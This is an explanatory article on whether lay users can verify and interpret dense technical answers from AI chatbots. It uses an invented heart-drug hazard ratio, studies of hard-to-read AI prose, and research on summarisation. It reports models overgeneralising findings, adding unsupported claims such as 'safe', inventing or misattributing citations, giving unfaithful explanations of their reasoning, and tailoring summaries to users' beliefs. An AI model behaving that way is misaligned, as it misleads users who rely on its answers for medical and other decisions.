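# Can lay users check dense technical answers from AI systems and put them in context?

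## What does it mean to check a technical answer?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer anyone's questions on medicine, law, statistics, software and science, often in the way one specialist would write to another. A dense technical answer packs many specialist terms, figures or steps of inference into few words. The person who asked for it may have no training in the subject, but still has to decide whether to believe the answer and what to do about it. Patients, jurors and clients have always faced the same problem with technical statements from experts.

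"Checking" an answer can mean several things, and a made-up case helps to separate them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a new heart drug works and receives this reply:

> The drug cut the composite endpoint by 30% (HR 0.70, 95% CI 0.52 to 0.94).

The drug, the trial and the figures are invented. The form is ordinary, and medical abstracts are full of such sentences.

### What the sentence means

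An endpoint is the outcome that a trial counts. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues, 2023) explains that a composite endpoint combines two or more outcomes, and a patient reaches it by having any one of them. Heart trials commonly combine nonfatal stroke, nonfatal heart attack and death from cardiovascular causes. Most trials count only the first event, so a patient who has a mild heart attack in March and dies in June enters the main result once, for the heart attack. Researchers like composites because events accumulate faster, so a trial can be smaller and shorter.

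"HR" stands for hazard ratio. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, define the hazard at a given time as the rate of events to expect in the next small interval, among people still at risk. In symbols, if T is the time at which a person has the event and Δ is a short interval,

h(t) ≈ P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ.

The hazard ratio is this rate in the drug group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means a lower rate on the drug. A ratio of 0.70 means that, among patients who had not yet had an event, those on the drug were having first events at 70% of the rate in the comparison group. The "30%" in the answer is 1 minus 0.70.

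A reader could easily take that 30% to mean that 30% fewer patients had an event. Dumas and Stensrud (2025) warn against this reading in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*. A hazard ratio compares momentary event rates, while a risk is the share of patients who have had an event by some date. The hazard ratio and the ratio of risks are nearly equal when events are rare, but differ more as events become common.

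The hazard ratio of 0.70 doesn't describe each patient's own benefit either, because it describes a population. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered gene that makes their hazard five times as high, and the drug halves the hazard of carriers and non-carriers alike. Carriers die sooner than non-carriers, especially without the drug, so by the fifth unit of time they make up 27% of the survivors on the drug but only 12% of the survivors without it. Because the two groups of survivors are no longer alike, the measured ratio moves from 0.5 towards 1, even though the drug still halves each patient's hazard.

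"95% CI" means 95% confidence interval, a range that expresses the uncertainty of the estimate. The 95% is how often intervals computed this way, over very many studies, would contain the true effect if all the assumptions behind them were correct. Many people instead read it as a 95% chance that the true effect lies between 0.52 and 0.94. Greenland and colleagues (2016) reject that reading in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, because this particular interval either contains the true effect or does not. The ends of the invented interval correspond to reductions in the event rate of 48% and 6%, so the trial leaves open both a large effect and a slight one. If the interval had contained 1, a reader could not have concluded from it that the drug lowered the rate at all.

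### Verifying, interpreting and putting in context

Verifying an answer means finding out whether it is true. For the invented reply, a reader would have to find the trial, compare its figures with those in the reply, and judge whether the trial was sound enough to support them. Interpreting an answer is working out what it means, as in the paragraphs above. Putting it in context means judging how large, certain, typical and relevant the effect is, and noticing what the answer omits.

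Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. A school pupil could search for the trial, find "0.70 (0.52 to 0.94)" in its abstract and correctly report that the figures match, without knowing what a hazard is. If the chatbot had made up the trial, a statistician could explain every symbol and still be wrong about the drug.

Someone who does both may still conclude that the drug saves lives, which nothing in the sentence supports. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues give readers of composite results three questions: whether the component events matter equally to patients, whether they occurred about equally often, and whether the treatment affected them similarly. In one diabetes-prevention trial they discuss, the composite was new diabetes or death. A reader who saw only the combined figure could have credited the drug with preventing deaths, when the difference came from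 fewer diabetes diagnoses. This can happen because, as *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* explains, each component counts toward the total according to how often it happens, regardless of its importance to the patient. To put the result in context, a reader also needs the patient's risk without the drug, which the invented answer does not give.

Interpreting a claim is different from verifying it, though the two are easy to confuse. A reader who asks the chatbot what a composite endpoint is, and gets a clear reply, understands the claim better but has learned nothing about whether it is true. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this distinction in its account of how people might review an argument they could not have produced. Clarifying questions can guide later checks, but they do not count as evidence.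 A check counts as evidence when it has a known chance of exposing the claim if the claim is false.

How much each task matters depends on the question. In *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot's answer* (2026), a column republished by the Kansas Press Association, the librarian Leo Lo distinguishes factual answers from interpretive, constructive and strategic ones. A reader can compare a factual answer with a source. An interpretive answer reflects a choice of evidence, a constructive one (such as a cover letter) has no single correct form, and a strategic one depends on the asker's goals and circumstances. The invented reply is factual in form, but the person who asked probably wanted to know whether to take the drug. That is a strategic question, and a verified hazard ratio is only part of what they need to answer it.

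### Who is a lay user?

A lay user is someone who lacks the training to produce or independently assess a given answer. This depends on the subject: a cardiologist is a lay user of an answer about software licences.

Even within a field, job titles don't always separate experts from lay users. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of researchers, clinicians, students and statistics teachers, excluding laypeople, and found widespread misreadings of confidence intervals. A clinician who has spent years reading trials may therefore be good at judging the choice of endpoint but struggle to explain the confidence interval.

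Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not confirm the answer by themselves, so they gave high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance examination. For each problem, they also asked whether the participant knew the answer at once, might solve it given time, or could not solve it. Studies should classify people by problem in this way, because the same person can be a lay user for one question and a competent judge of the next. A study that sorts people only by education will miss this difference.

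### Grounds, and explanations of them

The grounds of a claim are the evidence, sources, assumptions and reasoning on which it rests. The invented answer shows almost none of its grounds, which include a trial report, a list of the events in the composite, the number of patients and the length of follow-up. The single figure 0.70 also rests on the assumption that the ratio stayed the same throughout the trial, which Bartlett and colleagues think unlikely to hold exactly in practice. The verb "cut" implies that the drug caused the reduction, and the trial supports that only if the researchers assigned patients to the drug at random or adjusted adequately for the differences between the groups.

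A reader can ask the chatbot for the grounds for its answer, and the reply depends on how such systems work. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. It generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on the text before it. Current models usually generate working text, which developers call reasoning or thinking, before the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users this raw text. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, any reasoning visible to users of its models is a summary written by a different model.

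Many chatbots can provide citations by searching the web. The model generates a search request, the surrounding software returns text from the pages it finds, and the model generates an answer with that text added to its input and links attached. A model can also generate a reference without searching, and that reference may point to a source that doesn't exist. Even when a link is genuine, a reader has to open the page, as Lo advises, to learn whether it supports the sentence beside the link.

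Reasoning summaries, and explanations that a user asks for afterwards, may not show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the user asks where the 30% came from, and the chatbot replies that it took the figure from the trial's main analysis. That explanation is plausible, but if the model actually generated a typical-looking number for a heart drug, it is unfaithful, even if the number is right.

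*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that an explanation can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, because the model may have reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. There is particular reason to doubt a model's explanation of its own answer. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Researchers cannot simply look up the true process either, so they rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests start from different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

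An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader verify an answer. If it names a trial that exists, the reader can check the claim against that trial, however the model produced the name. Zhang and colleagues base their approach on this, asking whether a user can check the content of an explanation and leaving aside the model's inner workings. An unfaithful explanation becomes dangerous when the reader treats it as evidence that the model reached its answer carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons. The worst case may be that the judge wrongly believes the account shows how the model reached its prediction.

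### How experimenters score a reader's judgement

Most experiments on verifying follow one pattern. Participants see a series of AI answers, some right and some wrong, and accept or reject each. Several measures come out of the same tally:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, counting right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected.
- The share of right answers accepted is the number of right answers the reader accepts, divided by all the right answers shown.
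- The share of wrong answers accepted is the same calculation for the wrong ones. Accepting an AI answer that is wrong is over-reliance.
- False trust, in the definition of Palod and colleagues, is the number of wrong answers accepted divided by all answers accepted.

The last two are easy to confuse because they count the same mistakes, but they divide by different totals. The example below uses eight answers, four of them right, which is the mixture Palod and colleagues showed each participant. The verdicts are invented.

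| Reader's verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all eight | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Rejects all eight | 0% | 0% | 50% | undefined |
| Accepts three right, one wrong | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Accepts four right, two wrong | 100% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Accepts one right, none wrong | 25% | 0% | 62.5% | 0% |

Judging a reader takes more than one column of the table. The reader who accepts everything catches every right answer but has 50% accuracy and 50% false trust, the same as flipping a coin would give on average. The reader in the bottom row has no false trust but rejects three out of four right answers.

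Checking answers well requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which differs from a general willingness to accept answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study perception. The simplest measure of discrimination is the share of right answers a reader accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. It is zero for a reader who accepts everything or rejects everything. An aid that raises both shares by ten percentage points makes readers more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

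Signal detection theory usually expresses the gap as d′ = z(H) − z(F), which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives for visual tasks. H is the share of right answers accepted, F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The reader who accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. A reader who accepts 75% of both right and wrong answers has a d′ of zero.

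These measures also depend on how many of the answers are right. Suppose that 96 answers in 100 are right. A reader who accepts them all has 96% accuracy and 4% false trust, without discriminating between right and wrong answers. A reader who accepts 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones accepts 72 right answers and 1 wrong one. False trust falls to 1.4%, but accuracy falls from 96% to 75%. Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong so that indiscriminate trust would show up as failure. This makes discrimination measurable, but the false-trust figure from such an experiment does not predict how often people go wrong with a system that errs less.

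All of these scores measure verification. A participant who correctly accepts the answer about the heart drug is scored as correct even if they think "composite endpoint" means death. To test interpretation, an experimenter has to ask for something else, such as a restatement in the participant's own words. To test context, an experimenter might ask how many patients in a hundred the drug would spare a heart attack. For the invented answer, the correct response is that the sentence doesn't give enough information to tell.

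## Why are AI systems' technical answers hard to read?

The invented heart-drug answer is hard to read because of its terms. Its grammar is simple (a drug cut something by 30%), and a reader who looks up "composite endpoint" and "HR" can follow it. AI systems also write sentences with structures so hard to follow that a user who knows every word may still have to read them twice.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted how often AI models produce a set of constructions that slow readers down. They took these constructions from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language. They then trained a small model to test whether pressure to be brief could be one cause of the difficulty.

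### Constructions that slow readers

People read a word faster when the words before it make it predictable, so an unfamiliar pair of words slows them down. In a coding session, the model Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original." Programmers call a failing test red, so the sentence probably means that each new test failed on the original code, but even a programmer may pause at "verified red". Clark and colleagues measured this kind of unfamiliarity by counting the word pairs that never occur in a large body of comparison text and calculating how surprising each word was after the two before it.

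A second problem is the distance between related words. Readers have to keep a subject in mind until they reach its verb, for example, and a long gap strains working memory. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." Eight words separate "guitar" from "teaches". Linguists call such links between words dependencies. Long sentences tend to contain longer dependencies, so the researchers adjusted for sentence length.

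Relative clauses describe a noun. Readers generally find them easier when the noun is the subject of the clause, as in "the code that failed", than when it is the object, as in "the code that the engineer wrote". English also lets writers leave out "that" in the object form, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in "the others check behaviour the old code never reached". This puts "behaviour" and "the old code" side by side, with no word to signal that a new clause has begun.

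English speakers can also put nouns in front of other nouns, as in "coffee shop". With three or more, the reader has to work out which ones belong together. The researchers cite the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", and their AI examples include "horror movie soundtrack generator". *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, describes how writers produce such stacks by turning phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" into "user interface adaptation", which removes the small words that showed how the nouns were related.

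AI systems also use nouns as verbs. Claude Fable 5 told a user to "calendar it", meaning to put something in a calendar. "Bottle the whiskey" is easy to read because the verb is familiar, but "calendar it" makes the reader reinterpret a familiar noun, and recordings of brain activity suggest that people re-analyse the sentence when this happens. A lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one can cause similar difficulty. In "Puzzle patterns where this asymmetry bites", "bites" means "causes a problem". Readers work out who is doing what partly from whether the subject is living or lifeless, and here that clue is misleading.

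Most of these constructions save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and "bites" is shorter than "causes a problem". They are harder to read on average, but Clark and colleagues' examples also include "the job you hate" and the verb "mirrors", which hardly anyone would find difficult. A text with a high count is therefore likely to take more effort to read, but the count does not show that readers will fail to understand any particular sentence.

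### How often AI models use them

The researchers collected text from 14 language models. Nine were among the most capable at the time: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

Twelve of the models each held ten conversations (120 in total) on everyday topics such as learning the guitar or getting a first dog. The nine leading models also each looked for bugs in five software projects and explained their fixes (45 coding sessions in total). All 14 models each wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments (980 in total). In the chats and coding sessions, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user instead of a person. For the coding sessions, it was instructed to write like a developer who owned the project but did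 not know all of its code.

The researchers compared the AI text with human writing of roughly the same type: film and television subtitles for the chats, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for the coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. The differences they measured therefore reflect subject matter as well as style. A chatbot explaining mortgages will use different words from a film character even if it writes plainly.

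To separate the two, they paraphrased every AI sentence by using a translation program to translate it into Japanese and back into English. This changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. If a construction becomes rarer in the paraphrases, the original model could have expressed the same content without it.

All nine leading models used more rare word combinations than the human writers, and more inanimate subjects with verbs that need a living subject. Most also had longer gaps between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns, and more object relative clauses without "that" in conversation. The first two comparisons are weaker evidence because they cover only essays, and the human essays were by school pupils. A frontier model can use rarer word combinations than a pupil without being hard to understand.

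For almost all the leading models, translating the text into another language and back made rare word pairs less common in chats, coding and essays. Verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that" mostly became less common too. Object relatives *with* "that" became more common, so the translation program was adding an optional word that the models had left out. Stacked nouns and long dependencies decreased in the chats and coding sessions but changed little in the essays. Each essay was a reply to a single request, so Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression.

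Translation programs favour common wordings and would probably flatten a good essayist's prose too, so the round trip cannot show how a frontier model compares with a skilled human writer. It is more useful for comparing models with one another, since all the text went through the same program. The Llama text changed very little. Among three Olmo models of the same size, the text changed least for the base model, which has only learned to predict text, more for the version further trained to follow instructions, and most for the version that also learned to reason before answering. That last version resembled the frontier models. Since the three models are the same size, the differences probably come from the later training, although each stage of that training changes several things at once.

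Later training can also reduce the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of the three settings). In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The other differences are individually less certain because each model had only ten chats and five coding sessions, but nearly all are in the same direction.

Only the coding sessions closely resemble the dense technical answers that lay users receive. The study included no questions on law or statistics and no medical advice, and all the text was in English.

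### What a length penalty does to a model's grammar

Models learn from human writing, but Clark and colleagues think that a later stage of training makes them write less like humans. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and the training makes successful outputs more likely. A program checks the final answers, so nobody has to understand the text. A model can also work with only a limited amount of text at once, which favours packing more into fewer words. An older method rewards the answers that human raters prefer, but it tends to make answers longer, so the researchers consider the newer method the likelier source of compression.

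The researchers could not retrain a commercial model to test this, so they used Qwen2.5, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. In one description, "he" was the person acting, "mail" was the event, "a book" was the thing and "the kids" were the recipients. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the second is one token longer. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of a word.

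The model generated 16 sentences for each description, and a program gave each one a reward:

R = c × f − λn

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if not, f is 1 if the output is a single well-formed sentence and 0 if not, n is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. Training then made sentences with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

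Suppose that all 16 sentences are correct, that half have eight tokens and half have nine, and that λ is 0.01. The short sentences get a reward of 0.92 and the long ones 0.91. The short wording is only 0.005 above the average of 0.915, but this difference always favors brevity, and the training ran for 500 steps.

In half of the runs, the researchers penalised the model for drifting from its original word probabilities. This restraint gives the training a balance point, where the odds of the short wording are its original odds multiplied by e^(λΔ/β). Here λ is the length penalty per token, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β is the strength of the restraint, 0.04 in this experiment. The researchers tried length penalties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. If a model began by using each wording half the time, and the short one saved a single token, the formula gives final shares of about 56%, 68% and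 92% for the short wording. Without the restraint there is no balance point, and the preference can keep growing until training stops.

The results followed this pattern. With the restraint, the short wordings became gradually more common as the penalty rose. Without it, every run with a penalty ended up using the short wording almost all the time. Runs with neither penalty nor restraint ended up using it anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Unlike any of these models, people vary the wording with the context. For instance, they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

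The researchers also tested constructions that the training had not covered:

| Shorter and longer wording | In the training? | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| the book (that) the professor wrote | yes | moved to the short form, over 98% of the time without the restraint |
| was sure (that) the door was locked | no | moved towards the short form |
| the old house's roof / the roof of the old house | no | moved towards the short form, but only without the restraint |
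| a falling branch hit it / it was hit by a falling branch | no | no change |
| left early (in order) to catch the train | no | no change |
| ate all (of) the cookies | no | little room to change, as the original model nearly always used the short form |

A penalty on length can therefore change a model's grammar without anyone asking for terse language, if the reward treats both wordings as equally correct. The habit of dropping an optional "that" spread readily to other uses of the word, but hardly any further. This fits the finding that frontier models leave out "that" in object relatives. The experiment explains less about stacked nouns, newly made verbs and biting asymmetries, because none of the wording choices it tested involved them.

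The experiment also cannot show what happened at Anthropic or OpenAI. Clark and colleagues could not see how the companies trained their models, which may not have had a length penalty of this kind. In their data, Opus 5 wrote long answers as well as compressed sentences, which complicates the explanation. Three coding sessions, all with Opus 5, ended early because the model's replies had reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens. Pressure for brevity could still be responsible if it acted on the model's working text and the habit carried over into its replies, but the experiment did not test that.

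### "Claudish" and the developers' explanations

Users had already named the style "Claudish", meaning the English of Claude and similar coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a user. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary in very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships. His examples include "load-bearing", a builder's term that in Claudish describes something the rest of an argument or program depends on, and "gated on", which means unable to proceed until some condition holds.

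Deng built a program that translates Claudish into ordinary English, partly because many of the odd expressions turned out to be established terms from technical fields he did not know well. A model can use vocabulary from many professions at once, and no single reader is likely to know all of it.

A blogger at slhck.info (2026) objects to the order of information as well as the wording. After Claude edited a document, the blogger writes, the text refuted claims it had never introduced, with phrases such as "the prior runs the other way". It read as if the AI system were proving its reasoning instead of informing a reader. Simpler grammar would not fix that, because the reader would still be missing the start of the discussion.

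Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, offered an explanation in September 2026, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reported. He said Claude's developers concentrated on mathematics and code after Opus 4.6, the last model whose writing he was happy with until Opus 5.5. They also trained the newer models heavily to write technical explanations for other AI models. Language models can keep far more in working memory than people can, so text that suits them is too dense for human readers. Training included rewards that improved a model's understanding as well as rewards that improved a person's. Kernion argued that the more developers train a model in mathematics and code, the more they have to reward plain explanations to compensate.

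OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a simpler explanation for GPT-5.2. When asked at a meeting with developers in January 2026 about complaints that the model's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read", he replied, "I think we just screwed that up", TechRadar reported. The company had put its effort into coding and reasoning. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* describes this as a trade-off over resources that he did not expect to be permanent.

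If neglect made the prose hard to read, a company can fix it by paying attention to the writing. If Kernion is right, technical training keeps pushing the prose away from human readers, and the company will have to correct for this more as that training continues. Psycholinguistic research gives some support to Kernion's point about memory. Clark and colleagues cite studies in which language models with artificially limited memory matched human behaviour better than models without such limits. But his main claim, that the models learned a style suited to other models, is an insider's judgement, and ITHome's report includes no measurements from him to support it. Researchers could test the claim directly by comparing how accurately models and people answer questions about compressed and plain versions of the same text.

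The improvement in Opus 5.5 is consistent with either account, so it does not show which is right. Anthropic describes the model as easier to understand, with key information earlier in its responses, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports that Arena, a site that compares chatbots, found that the average sentence shrank from 12.14 words in Opus 5 to 10.03 in Opus 5.5. The average reply grew from about 453 words to 481. Plainer writing often takes more words, so readers may have more sentences to read even if each one is easier.

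### What is known about readers

Clark and colleagues inferred that certain constructions make AI text harder to read, because similar ones slowed people down in earlier experiments. They did not test anyone's comprehension. Their inference about effort is reasonable, but a reader who takes longer over a sentence may still understand it correctly. The researchers write that whether AI text is harder for people to understand has received little academic attention.

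In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), language models' explanations scored as more complex and harder to read than human ones on measures of the text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that papers at the CHI conference have become harder to read since 2021, reaching a Flesch score of 18.68 in 2026 (lower scores mean harder text). Chatbots arrived during this period, but the conference also removed its page limits in 2021, so the cause is uncertain.

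The Flesch formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so it ignores how the words fit together. "This asymmetry bites" would do well on sentence length even if it puzzled readers. Counting specific constructions avoids this problem, but it still doesn't measure whether readers understand the text.

Text that resembles human writing isn't necessarily easy to read either. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), a study by a marketing agency, found that Claude's word choice was moving closer to that of human writers while GPT's was moving away. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), the agency's measure of distance from human word use fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, but rose from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra. Yet on a separate score for ornate prose, GPT-6 Astra was closer to the human writers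 than Opus 5.5. A model assigned the ornateness scores, and the agency did not test whether anyone understood the articles.

It is also unclear how much of a lay user's difficulty comes from sentence structure and how much from unfamiliar concepts. Clark and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Martínez, Mollica and Gibson attributed the difficulty of legal language mainly to poor writing, and less to specialised concepts. If technical answers from AI systems are similar, plainer sentences would help a great deal. They would not help much with the heart-drug answer, because its sentence is already simple and the reader still needs to know what a hazard ratio is.

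Some users may not want plainer sentences. Deng says in the University of Waterloo interview that people familiar with the style can understand compressed output immediately, without repeatedly asking for a simpler version. That could save a lot of time for a programmer who reads hundreds of such messages a week. However, this is his impression, and he reports no test of what practised users understand. He also says the same output is surprisingly difficult for people who have spent little time with coding agents, as most lay users have.

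Practice probably helps more with phrases like "gated on", which a reader can learn in a minute, than with long dependencies, which are difficult because human memory is limited. Clark and colleagues expect many of the patterns they studied to remain hard even if people get used to AI prose. An experimenter could test this by giving practised and unpractised readers the same answers in compressed and plain versions, timing their reading, and asking them to restate each answer in their own words.

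## How can a technical answer hide what it rests on?

An answer can be easy to read and still hide what it rests on. Suppose the chatbot had said of the invented heart drug, "It prevents heart attacks." That sentence leaves out that the result came from one trial, that the trial counted several kinds of event together, and that the data were compatible with a reduction as small as 6%. Models often omit such details when they summarise. Citations and displayed reasoning can also hide an answer's basis, as can a tone that stays the same whether the model is reporting a fact or guessing.

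### Qualifiers lost in summarising

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full-length medical articles. The researchers looked for three changes that broaden a claim. A model might drop the quantity or the specific group, leaving what linguists call a generic, a statement about a whole category such as "parental warmth is protective". It could also change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

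One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. A summary by the AI model LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. The summary left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the unchanged body mass index. It also added the word "safe", although the conclusion that the model was summarising covered only effectiveness.

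Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of one of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 89 for LLaMA 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude models for summarising science because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is weak reassurance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its count doubled and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

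The researchers also used summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The odds that a model's summary of an article contained a broad claim were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which most readers will take as a statement about probabilities rather than odds. Odds divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities, and much larger when the event is common. For LLaMA 3.3 the paper gives an odds ratio of 39, although the share of texts with broad claims rose from 20% to at most 93%, less than fivefold.

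The odds of a broad claim almost doubled when the prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies". Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the overall tendency to make broad claims comes from training on human ratings, because raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. They did not test this.

Their figures measure broadening, which is not always an error. They used the original wording as the standard and did not judge whether the evidence would have supported a wider claim. If an abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats and the model wrote that coffee "does not" increase them, they counted the change as broadening, just as they counted the omission of the dulaglutide doses. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but recommends some scepticism about its conclusions, first because its definition is so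 specific.

A more serious change is presenting an association as a cause. Isch, Dörr and colleagues examined 194,631 social-science articles based on cross-sectional data, which are collected at a single time and so can rarely show what causes what. Yet 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). A chatbot can therefore summarize an article accurately and still repeat its overstatement. The team also found that AI models removed hedges and added causal claims where the articles had reported only associations.

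These tests included newer models than Peters and Chin-Yee used. The news site Silicon Canals reports that the team asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to summarise 100 articles with different prompts. Every model's summaries had a higher rate of unhedged causal claims than the abstracts when the prompt asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for an explanation of the real-world significance. Asking for caution lowered the average rate to 5%, but did not help with GPT-4.1.

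Lay users who find an answer too dense will naturally ask for a simpler version, which can leave out the qualifiers along with the jargon. Asking the AI to be cautious about causal claims seems to work much better than telling it to be accurate, although this comparison draws on two studies that used different models and counted different errors.

In medicine, giving a model the full paper instead of only the abstract may help keep it from overstating findings. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate the strength of claims in different parts of articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to contain stronger claims than discussion sections did. Isch and colleagues found no evidence that summaries of full texts differed from summaries of abstracts, but they studied social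 science, where Thelwall's pattern does not hold.

How strongly a model states a claim can depend on who asks. University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, a page about the same group's research, reports that models can adjust their summaries to a user's attitudes and beliefs. Two people could receive different accounts of the same paper, and neither would notice from reading only their own.

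A careful reader can notice that a sentence gives no number, patient group or time period, but can't tell from the sentence whether the source gave them. Lay readers may not feel that anything is missing. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions, worded as generics, in the past tense or with hedges, to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Laypeople judged the generics more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still, which may help explain why models write them so often.

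### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation lets the reader check a claim against its source, but the source may not exist or may not contain the claim. In *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers checked every citation for each problem separately, which produced four possible results. In the oddest one, the link led to a different source from the one named, but that source contained the information.

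Chatbots often invented sources in early 2025. In February of that year, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok). The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, with ten on each. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), which announced the results in *BMJ Open*, references scored 40% for completeness on average, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list.

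Developers have since replaced the models in the audit, but the problem persists. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could judge claims about medical causes and supply papers as evidence. The share of valid papers ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 58% for Gemini Pro. A model could classify a claim correctly and still invent the details of the article it cited as support.

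Chatbots used to give Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes about AI, references that did not exist. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), he reports that this has almost stopped with newer chatbots. The sources are now usually real, he writes, but the summaries overstate what is in them. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the simplest check, whether a reference exists, is becoming less useful.

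Experts also neglect that check. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found that more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 conference cited literature that does not exist, even though specialists in language technology had reviewed them.

When the cited sources are real, auditors have to compare each sentence with the page it cites. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for AI search engines and for "deep research" systems, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. A program split each answer into statements. For every pair of statement and source, it recorded whether the answer cited the source for that statement and whether a language model judged that the source supported it.

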